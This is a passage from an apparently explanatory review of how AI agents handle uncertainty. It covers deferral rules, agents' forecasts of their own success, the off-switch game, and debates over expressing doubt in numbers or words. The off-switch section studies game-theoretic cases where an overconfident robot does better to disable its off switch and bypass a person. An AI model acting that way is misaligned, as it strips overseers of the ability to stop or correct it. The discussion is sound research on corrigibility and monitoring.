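where *T* is the probability that the action moves the world from state *s* to state *s*′, and *O* is the probability of the observation in the new state. The symbol ∝ means that the agent then scales the results to add up to 1. Ringing a pharmacist doesn't alter the drug, so here the formula reduces to the calculation above. The best action at any belief is the one with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected value of the beliefs it may lead to. Asking brings no reward of its own, but the model still selects it when it improves later choices enough.

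A full plan specifies an action for every sequence of observations that might occur. With three actions and two possible observations at each step, a five-step plan has 31 decision points, so there are 3³¹ possible plans, or about 600 trillion. Algorithms can discard most of them without examining them, but the number grows so fast that exact solutions are rarely practical. Engineers usually approximate, for example by simulating a sample of possible futures.

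POMDP methods generally take *T* and *O* as known, as Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. Agents built on LLMs, which plan and use software tools over many steps, have no explicit model of either, and their own reasoning may also be wrong. Researchers therefore try to estimate directly what a POMDP would calculate, such as the chance that the task will succeed or the benefit of asking.

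### How errors accumulate

If an agent's task has twenty independent steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, all twenty succeed about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Small errors in confidence also compound. An agent that overestimates each step's chance of success as 98% would calculate a 67% chance that all twenty succeed.

Multiplying the steps' chances of success is correct only if the steps are independent. Lin and colleagues give a counterexample in which the success of two steps depends on one toss of a fair coin. An agent that gives each step a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated at every step, and the product is 25%. But the true chance that both succeed is 50% if both need heads, and zero if one needs heads and the other tails. For twenty steps with a 95% chance each, the true chance that all succeed could be anywhere from 0% to 95%.

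Runs that start well tend to continue well, so multiplying the success rates of individual steps underestimates the chance that a whole run succeeds. Lin and colleagues measured this in ALFWorld, a simulated household where tasks include finding an object and putting it somewhere. They counted a step as wrong if it took the agent further from its goal. For one model, multiplying the success rates of the first twenty steps gave 49%, but 62% of runs had no wrong step up to that point. Overconfidence makes the product too high, and this effect can be much larger. On chains of four school-maths problems, it raised the product of the model's stated confidences by about 47 percentage points, while dependence between the steps offset only 5. Multiplication also assumes that the agent cannot repair a failed step, but many agents can retry.

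Xia and colleagues describe how a weakly supported intermediate result causes a cascading failure when the system stores it or passes it to a tool and later steps treat it as established. For example, an agent that saves a guess to memory without recording how uncertain it was may later retrieve the guess as a fact. A confidence signal that ranks cases correctly is enough to choose which ones a person should review first, but halting a run automatically requires a threshold that means the same thing from case to case. If the software never receives the signal from the model, human reviewers cannot recover it later.

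Asking a second agent may not help much. The three pharmacists' answers were informative because their errors were independent. Three copies of one LLM are more like three pharmacists who read the same misprinted leaflet. If their errors coincide perfectly, three votes provide no more evidence than one. Agents that read one another's messages can also converge on an early, confident mistake.

### Declining and deferring

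The reject option, which Chow analysed in 1970, is a classic formal rule for declining to answer. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and *λ* for abstaining. The expected penalty for answering equals the chance of error, so a system should answer only if its best answer has at least a 1 − *λ* probability, by its own estimate, of being right. If the penalty for abstaining is 0.1, the system should answer when it is at least 90% sure.

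Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to abstaining, but when a system hands a case to a person, the expected loss depends on how well that person would do. In learning to defer, a system should hand over a case when its own expected loss exceeds the person's expected loss plus the penalty for asking. Suppose a chatbot answers questions about medicines, where a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and calling the pharmacist adds 0.02. For a rare new drug, the chatbot errs 30% of the time and the pharmacist, who has never dispensed it, errs 35% of the time. The expected loss is 0.37 if the chatbot defers and 0.30 if it answers, so it should answer and state its doubt. For a common drug in patients with kidney disease, the chatbot errs 6% of the time and the pharmacist 1%. Deferring now has the lower expected loss, 0.03 compared with 0.06, so the chatbot should hand over the case. A rule that defers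 whenever confidence falls below 90% would wrongly hand over the first case and wrongly keep the second.

Training a system to follow this rule is difficult. Mozannar and Sontag showed in 2020 that common training objectives based on confidence can fail to find the best combination of answering and deferring, even with unlimited data. They instead add "defer" to the system's possible answers and reward the system for choosing it on cases that the person it would defer to got right. The training data must therefore include that person's decisions, and the results may not carry over to a different person.

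When a task takes several steps, the value of asking also depends on when the agent asks. Suppose an office agent has a 30% chance of having picked the wrong contact from an address book, and asking the user reduces utility by 0.5. If its next step is only to open the contact's file, a mistake would reduce utility by 1, so asking would prevent an expected loss of at most 0.3 and the agent should carry on. If its next step is to email someone's medical records, a mistake would reduce utility by 20, so asking would prevent an expected loss of up to 6 and the agent should ask. Once it has sent the email, the chance of a mistake is still 30%, but asking can no longer prevent the loss. A threshold based only on the chance of a mistake would lead to the same decision in all three cases. Lin and colleagues adopt a measure from earlier work that captures these differences, the intervention advantage,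 which is the expected utility of intervening minus that of letting the agent continue.

KnowNo, which Ren and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask for help. An LLM scores the candidate actions, and the robot keeps those that score above a cut-off. KnowNo sets the cut-off from past cases so that the kept actions include the right one at a chosen rate. If exactly one action remains, the robot proceeds, and otherwise it asks. Suppose the cut-off is 0.2 and a user says "put the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. If the plastic bowl scores 0.55 and the metal one 0.35, the robot asks which bowl the user means. If they score 0.90 and 0.08, it puts the plastic bowl in the microwave without asking.

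This replaces an arbitrary confidence threshold with one that has a statistical guarantee, but the guarantee is again an average over all tasks, so the robot may be wrong more often on those it does unaided. The cut-off is also the same whatever the stakes, so the robot needs no more evidence when a mistake could mean heating a metal bowl than when it could mean putting a plate on the wrong shelf. Over a long task, the guarantee weakens quickly unless the developer calibrates the steps jointly. If each step's set contains the right action 99% of the time, all twenty sets in a twenty-step task are guaranteed to contain it only 80% of the time.

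### Can agents forecast their own success?

All of these rules need an estimate of how likely the agent is to succeed. Lin and colleagues tested the easiest way to get one, which is to ask the agent. At every step, the agent stated its confidence in its current action and the chance that the whole task would succeed, and the researchers compared the second figure with the outcome. Two models answered the same 300 questions, which required combining facts from several Wikipedia articles within six steps. Two smaller models did household tasks in ALFWorld, with a limit of fifty steps.

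| Model and task | Tasks completed | Stated minus actual success, early steps | Stated minus actual success, late steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, questions | 66% | −10 points | +29 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions | 72% | +25 points | +61 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B, household | 51% | −12 points | +42 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, household | 32% | +30 points | +83 points |

All four models were more overconfident late in a run than early. Most long runs fail, and the models did not lower their forecasts nearly enough to reflect this. Gemini's late figure is based on only 13 forecasts. Averaging over all steps hides the pattern in the two Qwen models, because their early underconfidence partly cancels their late overconfidence.

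The researchers also compared the forecasts with a baseline that used only the number of steps the agent had taken. On the household tasks, the step count separated successes from failures far better, with discrimination of 0.76 and 0.77. Qwen's forecasts scored 0.53, hardly better than guessing. Llama's scored 0.29, so a monitor that relied on them would have done worse than guessing. On the questions, where most runs were short, Gemini's forecasts beat the step count, and the comparison for the other Qwen model was inconclusive.

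Recalibration did not make Llama's forecasts informative. When the researchers adjusted the forecasts to match Llama's record, the result was practically a constant 11%, with almost no calibration error and no discrimination, like the Constant forecaster in the first section.

In the household runs, a warning would have been needed early. In runs with a wrong step, the first one came about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth of the way for Llama. At that step, both models stated about 85% confidence in the action. The agent got back to where it had been in roughly six out of ten of these runs, but no more than one in ten eventually succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps used to undo the damage. Harder tasks might also cause both early errors and eventual failure, so the figures don't prove that preventing the first error would have made the run succeed. They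 do suggest that a monitor which waits for the agent's own forecast to fall will intervene too late.

The evaluation covered one way of eliciting confidence and tested its only frontier model on the short task. It left out methods that train a separate model on features of the whole run, which other researchers report are well calibrated. Until a developer has tested such a method on the agent's tasks, fixed limits on what the agent may do are a useful second safeguard. A rule that the agent cannot delete files or send payments without approval works even when the agent's confidence is wrong.

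### When the request is unclear

An agent may know all the relevant facts and still be unsure what its user wants. If a user writes "book the usual hotel" but has stayed in two, the agent can find out which one she means by asking her, but not by searching the web. Asking her about a fact she doesn't know, however, wastes her time and leaves the agent just as unsure. An agent can't tell from a single confidence figure whether it is unsure about the facts or about what the user wants.

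The system also needs to choose the right question. One method that Lin and colleagues describe picks the question expected to remove the most uncertainty about the user's intent, measured in bits, but bits do not measure how much an answer matters. Suppose an assistant ordering the painkiller thinks the woman is equally likely to prefer tablets or capsules, and is 94% sure that the combination is safe. Asking about capsules would remove a full bit of uncertainty and settling the question of safety only a third of a bit, but the safety question matters far more unless she has strong feelings about capsules.

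*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studied unclear requests with a puzzle. A person who sees a target pattern tells an AI system which of 24 similar-looking pieces to place. The person cannot see the pieces, so "the pink spiral" may fit two of them. To measure the model's uncertainty, the researchers asked it, separately from its move, to give a probability for each piece. GPT-4.1 placed the right piece 53% of the time. When asked, it gave its chosen piece an average probability of 55%, but the probabilities it assigned to its output while making the move averaged 97%. Both measures separated right from wrong placements only modestly, scoring about 0.65.

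The elicited beliefs reflected the uncertainty caused by vague instructions well, but they reflected the uncertainty caused by look-alike pieces poorly. As the wording went from very detailed to vague, errors rose from 0% to 77%, and the beliefs went from the equivalent of an even split across fewer than four pieces to an even split across sixteen. When the researchers added similar pieces to the board, errors rose from 19% to 50%, but the beliefs hardly spread. Instead, the piece the model thought most likely often changed to a look-alike, and the model was nearly as confident in the new piece as in the old one.

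The models seldom asked for clarification. GPT-4.1 did so on 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. GPT-5's questions were at least somewhat well placed. It asked on 22% of the turns where the system in the original recordings had chosen the wrong piece, and on 11% of the turns where that system had chosen the right one.

To see what a better message could achieve, Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 people recorded turns and asked whether they would accept each placement.

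| What people saw | Accepted correct placements | Accepted wrong placements |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, with hedges only on wrong placements | 74% | 36% |
| Description, with hedges chosen by the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

A precise description helped people even without an estimate of uncertainty, because they could compare it with what they had asked for. Adding hedges to about half of the wrong moves helped further, but the researchers used the true answers to choose those moves, which no deployed system could do. When the model's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went, people did worse than with the description alone because they rejected many correct moves. However, on the turns used in this study, the model's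 confidence in its chosen piece did not distinguish right choices from wrong ones at all, so the result mainly shows the effect of nearly random hedges. A more informative signal might have helped. The participants also judged recordings, and their choices had no consequences for them.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot that is unsure of a person's preferences has reason to let her switch it off. The robot can act at once, which gives her a utility of *U*, or switch itself off, which gives her 0. It can also announce the action and wait for her to allow it or press the off switch. The robot aims to maximise her utility, but it has only a probability distribution for *U*, while she knows the value.

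Suppose a household robot is about to throw out a box of old papers. There is a 94% chance that she would be glad of the space, a gain of 1, and a 6% chance that the box holds letters she treasures, a loss of 20. Acting has an expected value of −0.26 and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 0.94, because she will stop the robot exactly when the letters matter to her. The advantage of waiting equals the value of the perfect pharmacist, and for the same reason. In general, with a person who always chooses correctly, it is

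Δ = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0).

The gain from waiting is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might help and might harm. The argument depends on the robot treating the human's intervention as information about *U*. If it modelled the off switch as going off at random, waiting would amount to a random choice between acting and stopping, which could never beat the better of the two.

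The argument weakens as the robot becomes surer of her preferences. At 99.9%, waiting is worth only 0.02 more than acting, so even a small cost of delay would tip the balance. A robot that is completely certain gains nothing by waiting for a perfect decision maker. If she might make a mistake, it does better to bypass her. (She may still know a fact that the robot lacks, which is one reason to keep an off switch even on a robot that understands her preferences perfectly.)

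Human error matters more here than it did with the pharmacist, because the robot cannot ignore the off switch once the woman has pressed it. She can ignore an unreliable report, so a fallible check cannot lower her expected payoff, apart from the time or money it takes. Suppose she has the same error rates as the fallible check and allows 95% of the good actions and 20% of the bad ones. If the robot is 94% sure that its action is good, waiting is worth 0.65 and it should still wait. If it is 99.9% sure, waiting is worth 0.945 and acting 0.979, so it does better to disable the switch. The change comes at about 99.7%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that bypassing a person can be right and give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off.

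The calculations in the original off-switch game assume that people err mostly when little is at stake and that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops both assumptions and proves that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics of its beliefs and the person's errors. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models the person's messages about her preferences, and also finds that the robot has less incentive to defer when it is too certain and knows that she is irrational.

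*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that a machine may have reason not to defer even to a perfectly rational person if the two see different things. Suppose an assistant has prepared either an old or a new software update, and only the user knows whether her computer is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely, and the two can communicate only through the assistant's request to install and the user's yes or no.

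| | Old computer | New computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old update | +3 | −1 |
| New update | −3 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she cannot tell which update it means, and the best average result is 1. If it installs the old update without asking and asks only about the new one, she can infer from a request that the update is new. She then agrees only if her computer is new, and the average rises to 1.75. So an assistant that serves her interests perfectly would sometimes act without asking her. Letting the assistant name the update would solve the problem in this example, because always asking would then average 2. But *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* warns that simple measures to encourage deference can backfire when each side has only part of the information.

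All these results also depend on the robot's probabilities being accurate. Suppose it estimates a 99.9% chance that she wants the papers gone when the true chance is 94%, and it correctly accounts for her errors as described above. It then disables the switch and throws out the box. The true expected value of doing so is −0.26, while the expected value of waiting for her decision would have been 0.65.

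## Arguments over which uncertainties should be put into numbers

Every rule described so far for acting, asking or deferring needs a probability, or at least a range, but not everyone agrees that doubt should be expressed this way. Many statisticians would give a probability for the answer to almost any factual question. Delacroix and colleagues reply that professionals are often unsure how to understand a situation, and that a percentage misrepresents this kind of doubt. Some language researchers want chatbots to express doubt much as people do, usually in words.

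### The case for numbers

In 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chance that a planned invasion of Cuba would succeed at 30%. The report that reached President Kennedy called this "a fair chance". He approved the Bay of Pigs invasion, which was a fiasco. The statistician David Spiegelhalter tells the story in Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist* as a warning about expressing probabilities in words, though we can't know whether Kennedy would have refused if he had read "30%". UK intelligence analysts now have a fixed scale, on which "likely" means a 55% to 75% chance.

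An invasion happens only once, so there is no frequency for the 30% to match, but Spiegelhalter doesn't think it needs one. Suppose he is about to toss a coin, and you give heads a 50% chance. He tosses it, looks at it and covers it. Nothing random is left, but your probability is still 50%, because it now describes your ignorance. Sometimes he uses a two-headed coin, to show that even the first answer depended on trusting him. He thinks nearly all the probabilities used outside games of chance, genetics and parts of physics are judgements like this, which rest on assumptions that may be wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* argues that a percentage is a convenient way to make the same sort of claim as "humanity probably won't land on Mars before 2050", which everyone understands.

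If probabilities are judgements, we can start to tell good ones from bad ones by checking whether they are consistent with each other. The mathematician Frank Ramsey showed in 1926 that the laws of probability follow from a person's preferences among gambles, and others later derived them from proper scoring rules. Suppose a chatbot gives a 70% chance that a combination of medicines is safe and, when asked separately, a 50% chance that it is unsafe. The two Brier penalties (squared errors) add up to 0.34 if the combination is safe and 0.74 if it isn't. With forecasts of 60% and 40%, the totals would be 0.32 and 0.72. The second pair scores better in both cases, so the first pair was a mistake even if no true probability exists.

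We can also check probabilities against outcomes. Spiegelhalter (2025), in *Communicating uncertainty about the future, the present and the past*, gave an audience at the Bank of England a quiz and asked them to rate their confidence in each answer from 5 to 10. He marked it with a version of the Brier score, so they lost points for exaggerating their confidence. Höltgen (2024), in *Practical foundations for probability*, shows that if forecasts are calibrated on a finite set of cases, people who act on them can anticipate the spread of gains and losses from a given policy.

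Numbers also make disagreement visible. Before the raid on Osama bin Laden's compound in 2011, some of President Obama's advisers put the chance that bin Laden was there at 30% to 40%, and others at 80% to 90%. If they had all said "quite possibly", Obama might not have noticed how much they disagreed.

Bayesians disagree about what probabilities are, though the practical case for putting uncertainty into numbers is the same either way. The Italian actuary Bruno de Finetti wrote that "probability does not exist". The line influenced Spiegelhalter, who says that probability probably doesn't exist in the everyday world, but that it is often useful to act as if it did. Costa (2026) objects in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “Probability Does Not Exist”* that this "as if" obscures de Finetti's point, which was only that probability is not an objective property of the world.

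Spiegelhalter accepts that "we can't always put things into numbers". Under what he calls deep uncertainty, nobody can list all the outcomes, let alone give each a probability. The bands on the Bank of England's forecast charts cover 90% of the probability and leave the other 10% for "something else". When a group of statisticians estimated how many people in the UK had caught diseases from infected blood, they rated their confidence in the figures as high for HIV, medium for hepatitis C and low for hepatitis B. *Don't know, can't know* (2011) explains why such ratings are needed by distinguishing five levels of uncertainty, two of which lie outside the model that produced the numbers. Some inquiries may not support even a rating, but Beauchemin and Staley (2026), in *Uncertainty*, use historical measurements of the speed of light to argue that investigating the uncertainty of a result is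 valuable even if it doesn't yield a figure.

### Doubt about how to understand a situation

Those limits all concern what we know about the facts, but Delacroix and colleagues raise a different objection. They agree that a doctor can use a statement such as "70 percent likelihood of bacterial infection". Their main case, however, is a patient whose vague complaints may point to domestic abuse. A diagnostic system can assign a probability to each medical condition and still leave the doctor unsure how to interpret the symptoms if trauma affects how they appear, what to write in the record when the patient's safety may depend on it, and whether it is right to ask directly about abuse when disclosure could itself be dangerous.

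Delacroix and colleagues call this doubt hermeneutic, as opposed to epistemic. Part of it is ethical and arises because human values are unfinished. They think even Knight's category of unmeasurable uncertainty does not cover it, because a probability may be the wrong thing to ask for even if the doctor could calculate one.

They also worry about how numbers affect the people who use them. They argue that a percentage directs a doctor's attention to one variable, while open doubt makes the doctor look more widely, and that doctors who see only percentages may gradually lose the ability to notice what the percentages leave out. They would prefer a system to say that the pattern of visits warrants attention to the family as well as the symptoms, and that giving the patient more time to talk might help. For a teacher marking an essay on religious themes, the software could flag which of its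 comments depend on a contested cultural interpretation and which are about technique.

Numbers suit some of the doubts in the doctor's case well, however. Whether someone is hurting the patient, for example, is a question of fact. Suppose the chance of abuse is 15%, and that asking in private gains 10 if there is abuse and loses 1, through embarrassment and strained trust, if there isn't. The doctor should ask whenever the chance is above 1/11, or about 9%. At 15%, abuse is unlikely but she should still ask. A system that wrote "abuse is unlikely" instead of giving the number might have discouraged her.

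What she should record also depends partly on facts, such as the chance that a violent partner will see the notes. But she might know all these facts and still be unable to decide how to weigh the patient's safety against her wish for silence. Some philosophers would use numbers even then. They assign a probability to each moral view, multiply it by how strongly that view favours an action, and add up the results, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains.

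Say the doctor gives 60% to the view that respecting the patient's silence comes first, which makes recording the suspicion slightly wrong (−1), and 40% to the view that protection comes first, which makes it clearly right (+5). The expected value of recording it is 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4, so she should record it. If she had followed only the more probable view, she would have kept quiet and ignored the higher stakes under the other.

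However, the two views have no common unit. If a point on the second view's scale is worth only a fifth of a point on the first's, the total becomes 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.2, and the advice reverses. Philosophers have proposed a universal scale, or rules that give each view influence in proportion to its probability, but none is generally accepted. Other philosophers think the comparison is impossible, or that a person's doubts about basic moral principles make no difference to what she ought to do.

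The 60% also cannot be checked against outcomes, and that check is what makes other probabilities useful. If the doctor gives a 15% chance of abuse in each of a hundred cases, someone might eventually find out how many of those patients were being abused, but no outcome will show that silence was the right priority in sixty cases out of a hundred. A survey could establish that 60% of doctors would leave the suspicion out of the record, and she might well want to know that, but that figure is not the probability that they are right.

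So Delacroix and colleagues have a good argument against putting a percentage on the choice between values, but a weaker one against using percentages elsewhere in the case. A system could use percentages there and handle the choice between values separately. In *Keep it complex* (2010), Stirling recommended that scientific advice to governments be "plural and conditional". He said that when experts disagree over how to frame the options or the harms, they should set out several reasonable interpretations and state the assumptions and values behind each. He calls this kind of disagreement ambiguity, a word decision theorists use in a different sense.

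Stirling's main evidence is 63 studies on the health and environmental costs of energy technologies. Many of them gave a tiny range of uncertainty or none, yet their results differed by orders of magnitude and could justify almost any ranking of the technologies. His preferred method, multicriteria mapping, has people score and weight the options and shows how their rankings depend on how they frame the problem. It uses numbers within each point of view but doesn't average them into a single answer. For the doctor, a system might write: "There is about a 15% chance of abuse. Putting her safety first favors recording your concern now, while putting her control over her records first favors asking her before you write anything."

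### Who should choose the words

Delacroix and colleagues want professional communities to decide when a system raises such a concern and how it words it, rather than leaving this to developers or to each doctor's own settings. In a process they call participatory refinement, a community would negotiate the categories of doubt and the language for them, and keep revising both. For domestic violence, the group might include physicians, ethicists and patient advocates. The software would have to learn from the changes the group agrees on and help its members compare alternatives.

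In a January 2026 interview, Delacroix gave the example of a GP who flags an output as dangerous because it left out key diagnostic tools, and then works out with other GPs how the system should express incompleteness. This would be useful, but the missing medical content is an ordinary gap in knowledge. A developer could fix much of it without asking anyone to negotiate over values.

The choice of members may determine the outcome. Doctors who fear complaints might want cautious wording that commits them to nothing. Some survivors of abuse might want doctors to ask outright, while others might dread any written record. Amodio's *A Post-Normal Science Framework for Rethinking EU AI Governance* draws on a school of thought that favours "extended peer communities", in which people other than accredited experts help assess the evidence. This gives survivors a voice, but it doesn't settle whose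 wording prevails if they and the doctors disagree. A group that agrees on one wording may also hide the disagreement it was meant to preserve. Stirling saw this on committees that set standards for toxic substances, where members could spend hours negotiating a single interpretation. He thought it would often have been more accurate to document why they differed.

The proposal also assumes that the user is acting as a member of a profession. The woman with the sore back asks a chatbot about painkillers as a private person, and there is no obvious body to negotiate for everyone who asks such questions.

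Delacroix and colleagues do not report a trial, and they list evaluating the effect on professional judgement among the priorities for research. Flynn (2026), in *Inside ‘RSS’*, summarises an interview with Neil Lawrence, who co-wrote the paper and edits the journal that published it. Lawrence says that participation is slower at first but prevents serious mistakes and leads to better decisions in the long run. This is plausible, but the summary gives no data. The nearest precedent may be "safe uncertainty", an idea from family therapy since applied in child protection. The professional combines expertise with open doubt, rather than promising the family an impossible certainty. Spiegelhalter recommends this approach, so on cases like the doctor's he is closer to Delacroix than his enthusiasm for numbers might suggest.

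### Should systems hedge as people do?

In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) argue that systems should partly imitate how people express doubt. They found 53 papers since 2022 on getting language models to express uncertainty. About 61% of the methods expressed it in numbers, and only 19% worked it into fluent sentences.

Because chatbots converse, users tend to interpret them as they would a person, and Ulmer and colleagues think some of this is inevitable. They want the cues that users will look for anyway to be accurate, but they don't want chatbots to seem more human. When we listen to a person, we judge how reliable the speaker is and how plausible the claim sounds. This is harder with a chatbot, because we can't see its reasoning and often ask it questions because we don't know enough to judge the answer.

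They also argue that vague words can be more honest than figures. An estimate of "63%" implies a precision that the model likely lacks, while "probably" shows that the estimate is rough. People differ in what they mean by such words, but each person tends to use them consistently. If a chatbot did too, its users could learn roughly what probability it means by "probably".

But people also hedge for reasons other than doubt. "You might have misunderstood this paragraph" is a polite way to tell someone that they did, and people hedge more when speaking to a boss or a teacher. They also hedge to protect themselves, since a speaker who said "I'm sure" is held more responsible if the claim turns out to be false. Ulmer and colleagues acknowledge these motives, and experiments suggest that listeners take them into account. If a system copied all human hedging, it would include the polite and self-protective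 hedges, and users could not tell which hedges meant that the answer might be wrong.

It would also copy the words without the stakes that make them credible. When a pharmacist says "I'm certain", she puts her reputation at risk, which is some reason to believe her. Flynn, summarizing the Lawrence interview, points out that AI systems have no social or reputational stakes. The developer does have a reputation, but a single answer is unlikely to damage it much.

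Models already seem to have picked up some of these habits. Ulmer and colleagues put the same 250 trivia questions to six commercial models and varied the social roles. With no roles assigned, most models expressed their confidence only in words, only in numbers, or not at all. When a model played a citizen addressing a monarch, it almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both forms. The match between stated confidence and accuracy also changed drastically from role to role. The models were small or older, such as GPT-4o mini, so newer models may behave differently. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a related finding that models are less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario is severe or a user sounds anxious, which is when an explanation may matter most.

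Models' spontaneous hedges are only a weak sign of error. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged answers 40% of the time. The discrimination score was 0.56, compared with 0.5 for guessing. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports earlier results suggesting that models' stated confidence mimics the language of their training data and does not reflect real uncertainty.

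Ulmer and colleagues would answer that they want models to imitate people selectively. They ask for consistent wording across conversations, which the models in their experiment did not achieve. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) shows how a developer could attempt this. The method estimates how much confidence each hedge in a list conveys, then has a model rewrite an answer using hedges that match the intended level, without considering politeness. But the estimates came from a group of language models, not human readers, so a hedge may not convey the intended confidence to people.

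Developers have other reasons to make a model hedge. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) scores models on how receptive they are in conversation, and it credits hedges because they reduce the other person's urge to argue. That may be good in a political debate, but a medical chatbot trained to score well on this measure might hedge answers it had good reason to state plainly. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) notes that existing research does not distinguish performed hesitancy from hedges that mark real doubt, so the two would be hard to separate afterwards.

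### What each position predicts

If the case for numbers is right, people who see a probability will act more closely in line with their own stakes than people who see only "probably". If both were told that a combination is 90% safe, the woman with the sore back would leave the painkiller and her neighbour, who needs relief more, would take it. The argument would be much weaker for the general public if most readers treated 90% as a yes.

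If Delacroix and colleagues are right, doctors who see only percentages will consider fewer explanations for a patient's visits than doctors who see an open invitation to look further, and the gap will widen as they keep using the system. A trial would need to compare an invitation written by the developer with one written by a professional community, because otherwise a benefit might come from the wording alone. Researchers could count missed cases of abuse, and ask patients and independent clinicians to rate the decisions that have no correct answer.

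The anthropomimetic argument implies that people will rely on a chatbot more appropriately when it expresses a sound estimate in natural, consistent wording than when it adds a bare percentage. If the objection is right, people will discount a hedge wherever politeness could explain it, for example when the chatbot is correcting them. An experiment could test this by keeping the sentence and the chance of error the same and varying only whether the chatbot is answering a question or contradicting the user.

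## Experiments on how people read uncertainty expressed by other people

The arguments for numbers, for words and for open doubt all depend on claims about how people will read a message. Many experiments testing these claims used a person or an institution as the speaker. The oldest problem they address is that different people often use the same word to mean different likelihoods.

### Attempts to fix the meaning of words

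In March 1951, a US intelligence estimate concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies was "a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board behind the estimate, what odds the board had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he then asked the other board members what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. It was the board's 29th estimate, and Kent began to wonder whether its members had really agreed on any of them.

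Kent and a colleague drew up a chart matching phrases to odds. They first listed eleven phrases and gave odds for each, but saw that the evidence could not justify such fine distinctions, so they started from the odds instead and settled on five bands. Kent also wanted analysts to keep the word "possible" for important events whose chances they could not estimate (decision theorists call this situation ambiguity), and never to write "distinctly possible" or "just possible".

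Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the poets, resisted. One accused him of giving language "a bogus precision". Kent admitted they were right that there are probably as many poets among readers as among writers, and that these readers will miss a precise meaning however carefully the analyst chooses the word. The CIA concedes in its introduction to the essay that Kent's efforts "did not prevail". In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark reported a survey from the same period in which there was general agreement on "probable" and some equivalents but much disagreement on other terms.

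The current US rules followed two much larger failures, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons. According to the National Intelligence University (2024), these led Congress to demand checks on whether analysts express uncertainty properly. The resulting directive, known as ICD 203, dates from 2007. Its present version, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), requires analysts to choose from one of two lists of seven terms, each with a probability range. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, has its own scale, which goes back to the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010).

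| Kent's chart | ICD 203 (first list) | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| almost certain: 87–99% | almost certain: 95–99% | virtually certain: 99–100% |
| | very likely: 80–95% | very likely: 90–100% |
| probable: 63–87% | likely: 55–80% | likely: 66–100% |
| chances about even: 40–60% | roughly even chance: 45–55% | about as likely as not: 33–66% |
| probably not: 20–40% | unlikely: 20–45% | unlikely: 0–33% |
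| | very unlikely: 5–20% | very unlikely: 0–10% |
| almost certainly not: 2–12% | almost no chance: 1–5% | exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |

A US intelligence analyst would call a 60% chance "likely", but a climate scientist would call it "about as likely as not". The IPCC's bands also overlap, so "likely" can be a correct description of a 95% chance, but the IPCC's earlier *Communication of uncertainty in the Working Group II Fourth Assessment* capped "likely" at 90%.

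The choice of bands affects which decisions a reader can make from a word. The woman with the sore back should take the painkiller only if the chance that it is safe exceeds 95.2%, and her neighbour's threshold is 80%. If a pharmacist who follows ICD 203 tells them that it is "very likely" safe, he can take it but she should not. If the pharmacist follows the IPCC scale, he can still take it, but she can't tell whether she should, because her threshold falls inside the band.

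### Whether readers follow the scale

In 2009, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues showed 223 people sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probabilities they thought the authors had in mind. Even when people could look up the IPCC's official definitions, they read terms such as "very likely" and "very unlikely" as closer to 50% than those definitions. Their readings also varied with their political ideology and their views on climate change. In 2014, Budescu's group found the same shift towards 50% in samples from 24 countries, working in 17 languages.

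This pull may be partly arithmetic: if a term means 99% or more, almost every misreading will be too low, so even a few confused readers will lower the average. Whatever its cause, the pull can change decisions. Suppose a pharmacist says that the combination is "very likely" safe and means at least 90%. If the neighbour reads this as 75%, his estimate falls below his threshold and he spends the night in pain unnecessarily.

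Budescu and colleagues also tried printing the range beside the word, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Readings then came closer to the official meanings, though they still differed somewhat, and people distinguished better between neighbouring terms. This is easy to do and spares the reader from finding and remembering a table in an appendix.

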